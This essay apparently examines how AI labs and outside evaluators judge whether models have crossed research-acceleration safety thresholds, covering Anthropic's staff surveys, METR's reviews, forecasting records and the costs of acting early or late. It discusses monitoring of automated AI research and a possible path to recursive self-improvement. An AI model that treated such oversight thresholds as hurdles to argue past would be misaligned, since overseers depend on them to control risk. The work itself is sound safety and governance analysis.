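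Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Better models come from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of their product, so with the same computing power, labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find.

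Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. The match is only modest support, because slightly different assumptions would have given an estimate of five or fifteen times. Researchers also disagree about how to infer real speed-up from visible output. Thomas Kwa has modelled what Anthropic's reported code output implies about its researchers, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

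### Staff opinions as evidence about thresholds

Companies have increasingly relied on their own employees' opinions as tests have become saturated. As with the biology tests, high scores on tests of AI research no longer help to rule out a danger, so companies need other evidence. Employees who use the model every day are an obvious source.

In a LessWrong post, wunan discusses an Anthropic system card. The model was close to saturating the company's tests of AI research ability, and heavy users gave a median estimate that it doubled their productivity and a mean estimate that it more than tripled it. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few people gave very large answers. For example, answers of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 9 have a median of 2 and a mean of 3.2. Readers of the post doubted the numbers, citing METR's first developer trial.

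In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey among the unpublished evidence that the argument relied on, along with internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had run its own tests of the model and there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. **A threshold decision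 can therefore be right even when the evidence offered for it is inadequate**, but that does not justify accepting the same kind of evidence for a stronger model.

A larger sample would fix only part of this, because asking more people averages out individual mistakes but not mistakes they share. In METR's first trial, the developers as a group were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

The direction of the likely error also depends on the question. Staff asked how much faster AI makes them may overestimate, as those developers did, which would make a company act too early. Staff asked whether a model could do a colleague's job may underestimate the model, if they resemble the radiologists and dermatologists who gave good advice too little weight, and the company would then act too late.

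The biggest claimed speed-ups would still be large after correcting for an error like the developers'. The developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overstated their speed by about half. The same proportional error would reduce a claimed speed-up of 12 times to about 8. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with much better tools, but a sceptic would need to explain a much bigger one to conclude that AI isn't helping at all.

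Incentives can also influence judgements about whether a model has crossed a threshold. An employee who says it has may create extra work for the team or delay a release, but may also own shares that rise when investors think progress is fast. These interests can affect how employees answer a vague question even if they don't lie. Outside evaluators have competing interests too. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

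Anthropic's statements in the summer and autumn of 2026 show how much can depend on wording. Its policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

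METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files in the US before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it said that it had met it. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thinks the observed acceleration was already enough.

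Basing a safety decision on a model's expected capabilities lets a company start on safeguards before it needs them. It also makes the decision harder to check, because an outsider can test a claim about what a current model does but would need Anthropic's internal forecasts to judge a claim about the next one.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks, which weakens the case for a company to wait for observed results. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

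Todd's own forecast is one of the examples. Although he was more bullish than most, he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Forecasters did better in an earlier check by Epoch AI, which compared the median answers to a survey with benchmark scores at the end of 2025. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and were also close on RE-Bench. But they expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and models reached 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. So forecasters don't always underestimate progress on benchmarks, but their large errors have mostly been underestimates.

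Forecasts of the effects measured in METR's first trial and the wet-lab trial were too high. These are only two trials, both with models from 2025, but together with Todd's results they suggest that people may underestimate how fast scores will rise and overestimate how much a model with a given score will help the people using it. Someone who corrects only the first error will expect real-world effects too soon.

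Todd cites revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Revenue doesn't measure whether a tool helps, since people can like a tool that slows them down. But it is hard to explain why customers would renew contracts on that scale if high scores meant little in practice.

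### The costs of the two mistakes

A company can impose unnecessary safeguards because it takes an inflated score at face value, or it can dismiss a real danger because scores so often overstate usefulness. For example, suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that one company adds safeguards whenever a model's benchmark scores are high enough, while another waits until a trial has found an effect.

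| | Acts on scores | Waits for a measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that get safeguards | 9 | 6 |
| Harmless models that get safeguards | 27 | 9 |
| Share of safeguards that were needed | 25% | 40% |
| Dangerous models released without them | 1 | 4 |

The second company looks more accurate and adds safeguards to 21 fewer models, but it releases three additional dangerous models without safeguards. Waiting is the better policy only if releasing a dangerous model unprotected is less than seven times as bad as having to safeguard a model (21 / 3). The ratio is surely far higher for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but it may well be lower for one that sometimes writes bad code.

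People who want safety decisions to rest on benchmark scores can also point out that scores arrive within days, whereas a trial takes months and may test people who haven't learned to use the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's findings on Anthropic to mean that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, with less than a year to go on a naive extrapolation. If that is roughly right, a policy that requires two rounds of trials before any action would be too slow.

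There is also a good case for relying on measured effects. Safeguards block legitimate work, and the biologists and security researchers who lose access are often the people best placed to defend against the danger. Repeated false alarms can also teach people to ignore warnings, as with the sepsis alerts. If the first company's managers came to ignore half of their warnings at random, they would still safeguard 18 models but leave about 5.5 dangerous ones unprotected, which is worse than the second company on both counts.

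The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is close to the threshold. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold was 2. Two companies could read those numbers correctly and still have different obligations. A company that must act unless it can show it is below the threshold would have to act, while one that must act only after showing it is above would not.

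For severe harms, high benchmark scores should be enough to trigger steps that a company can reverse, such as restricting access while it investigates, and to start work on stronger safeguards. Permanent or very costly restrictions need better evidence, and so does any decision to relax safeguards because a model is supposedly less useful than its scores suggest. An expert's poor opinion of the model or a general belief that benchmark scores overstate usefulness isn't enough to justify relaxing them.

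The length of the delay also matters. Suppose a steady fourfold gap means a dangerous ability becomes usable eight months after the scores first suggest it, and that safeguards take six months to build. A company that starts when it sees the scores will finish with two months to spare. If it first waits for the results of an eight-month trial, about as long as the wet-lab study took, its safeguards will be six months late.
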